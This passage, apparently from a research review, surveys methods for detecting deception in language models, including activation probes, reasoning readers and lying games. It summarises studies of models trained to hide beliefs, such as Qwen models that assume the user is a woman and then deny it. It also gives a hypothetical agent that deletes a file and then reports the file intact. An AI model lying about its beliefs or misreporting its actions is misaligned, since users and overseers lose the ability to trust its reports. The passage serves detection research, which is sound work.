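Researchers could look for statements the model knows to be false, whether or not it means to deceive. Such examples are easier to produce, but the model may have learned to say something false as a reflex, or the prompt may have changed its belief. Fiction is also hard to classify, because it's unclear whether a made-up character who tells the truth has said something false.

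Researchers could also take their labels from the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly certain. But deception that the model doesn't write about would be labelled as honesty, and a probe might learn to recognise writing about deception rather than deception itself.

A third option is to train a belief or a lie into the model, so that the researchers know what it is hiding. Training directly changes the model's outputs, but may not change its beliefs. To check whether it has, researchers need the same kinds of test as for any other belief. If they have also trained the model to deny the belief, they can't check by just asking it.

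When a model works on a real task, its actions can contradict its words, which is better evidence of deception than words alone. For example, an assistant might delete a file and then report that the file is intact. But a complicated task also allows more innocent explanations for the contradiction, and current models may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on agents that use software tools under pressure. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.979 for replies that a judge had labelled as falsification, but it detected only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of neutral turns. The activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts written by Gemini. GLM-4.7-Flash hadn't deceived anyone, so this probe detects signs of falsification in a text, not necessarily the state of a model that is falsifying something.

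The last workaround is to train on simple cases and hope that the detector also works on serious ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check this without confidently labelled examples of the serious cases, though they don't claim that it will fail.

They also propose games in which players gain by lying. If two equally good players each win half their games, and one wins more often after receiving a lie detector, the detector provides useful information. This test doesn't require anyone to decide which statements were deceptive. The game would have to vary, because in a game like Werewolf a detector could succeed just by recognising which player has the werewolf role.

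### Lies with a verified belief behind them

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, combined two of the workarounds by training models to hide something and using the models' written reasoning to check that they knew what they were hiding. They trained 13 models from two versions of Qwen. For each, they wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected and lightly edited the model's responses, and trained the model on those responses without the prompt.

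Some of these models assume that the user is a woman but deny it when asked. If the user requests a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", the model uses the feminine form of "pleased" and writes in its reasoning that it knows the user is female. When the user asks directly what gender the model thinks they are, it writes the same in its reasoning but replies that it has no information about this. The assumption also affects tasks outside the training data, which a memorised denial would not explain.

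For comparison, the researchers told ordinary models to lie about trivia, using 64 system prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. They tested two activation probes, a detector based on word probabilities, and a language model that read the written reasoning. On prompted lies by the original versions of the 13 trained models, the probes and the word-probability detector had median balanced accuracies between 0.81 and 0.85. On the trained lies, the older probe and the word-probability detector fell to about chance (0.50 to 0.52), and the newer probe, based on the question "Did you lie?", fell to 0.65. The language model that read the reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the belief.

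This is strong evidence that success on acted lies doesn't guarantee success on other kinds. It is less clear that acting makes the difference, because the topic also changed. The prompted lies were about trivia, while the trained ones were about the model's own knowledge and behaviour. The original system prompts could help separate the two explanations. An untrained model given the prompt about the user's gender would act out the same lie that the trained model tells without a prompt. If the probes caught the acted lie but missed the trained one, the change of topic couldn't be the reason.

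Cooney and colleagues also rechecked a headline result from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with 1% false alarms. After correcting an error in how the code set the cut-off, they got 73.2%. The correction does not change the study's AUROCs.

A newer study, *Telling FIBS* (2026), trained probes on a more varied collection of falsehoods than earlier work had used. It reports that these probes are highly effective in Cooney and colleagues' setting, where the model lies about a hidden goal. The activations therefore contain usable information about these lies that the earlier probes missed. *Telling FIBS* argues for both richer data and more flexible probes, so the improvement may not come from better examples alone.
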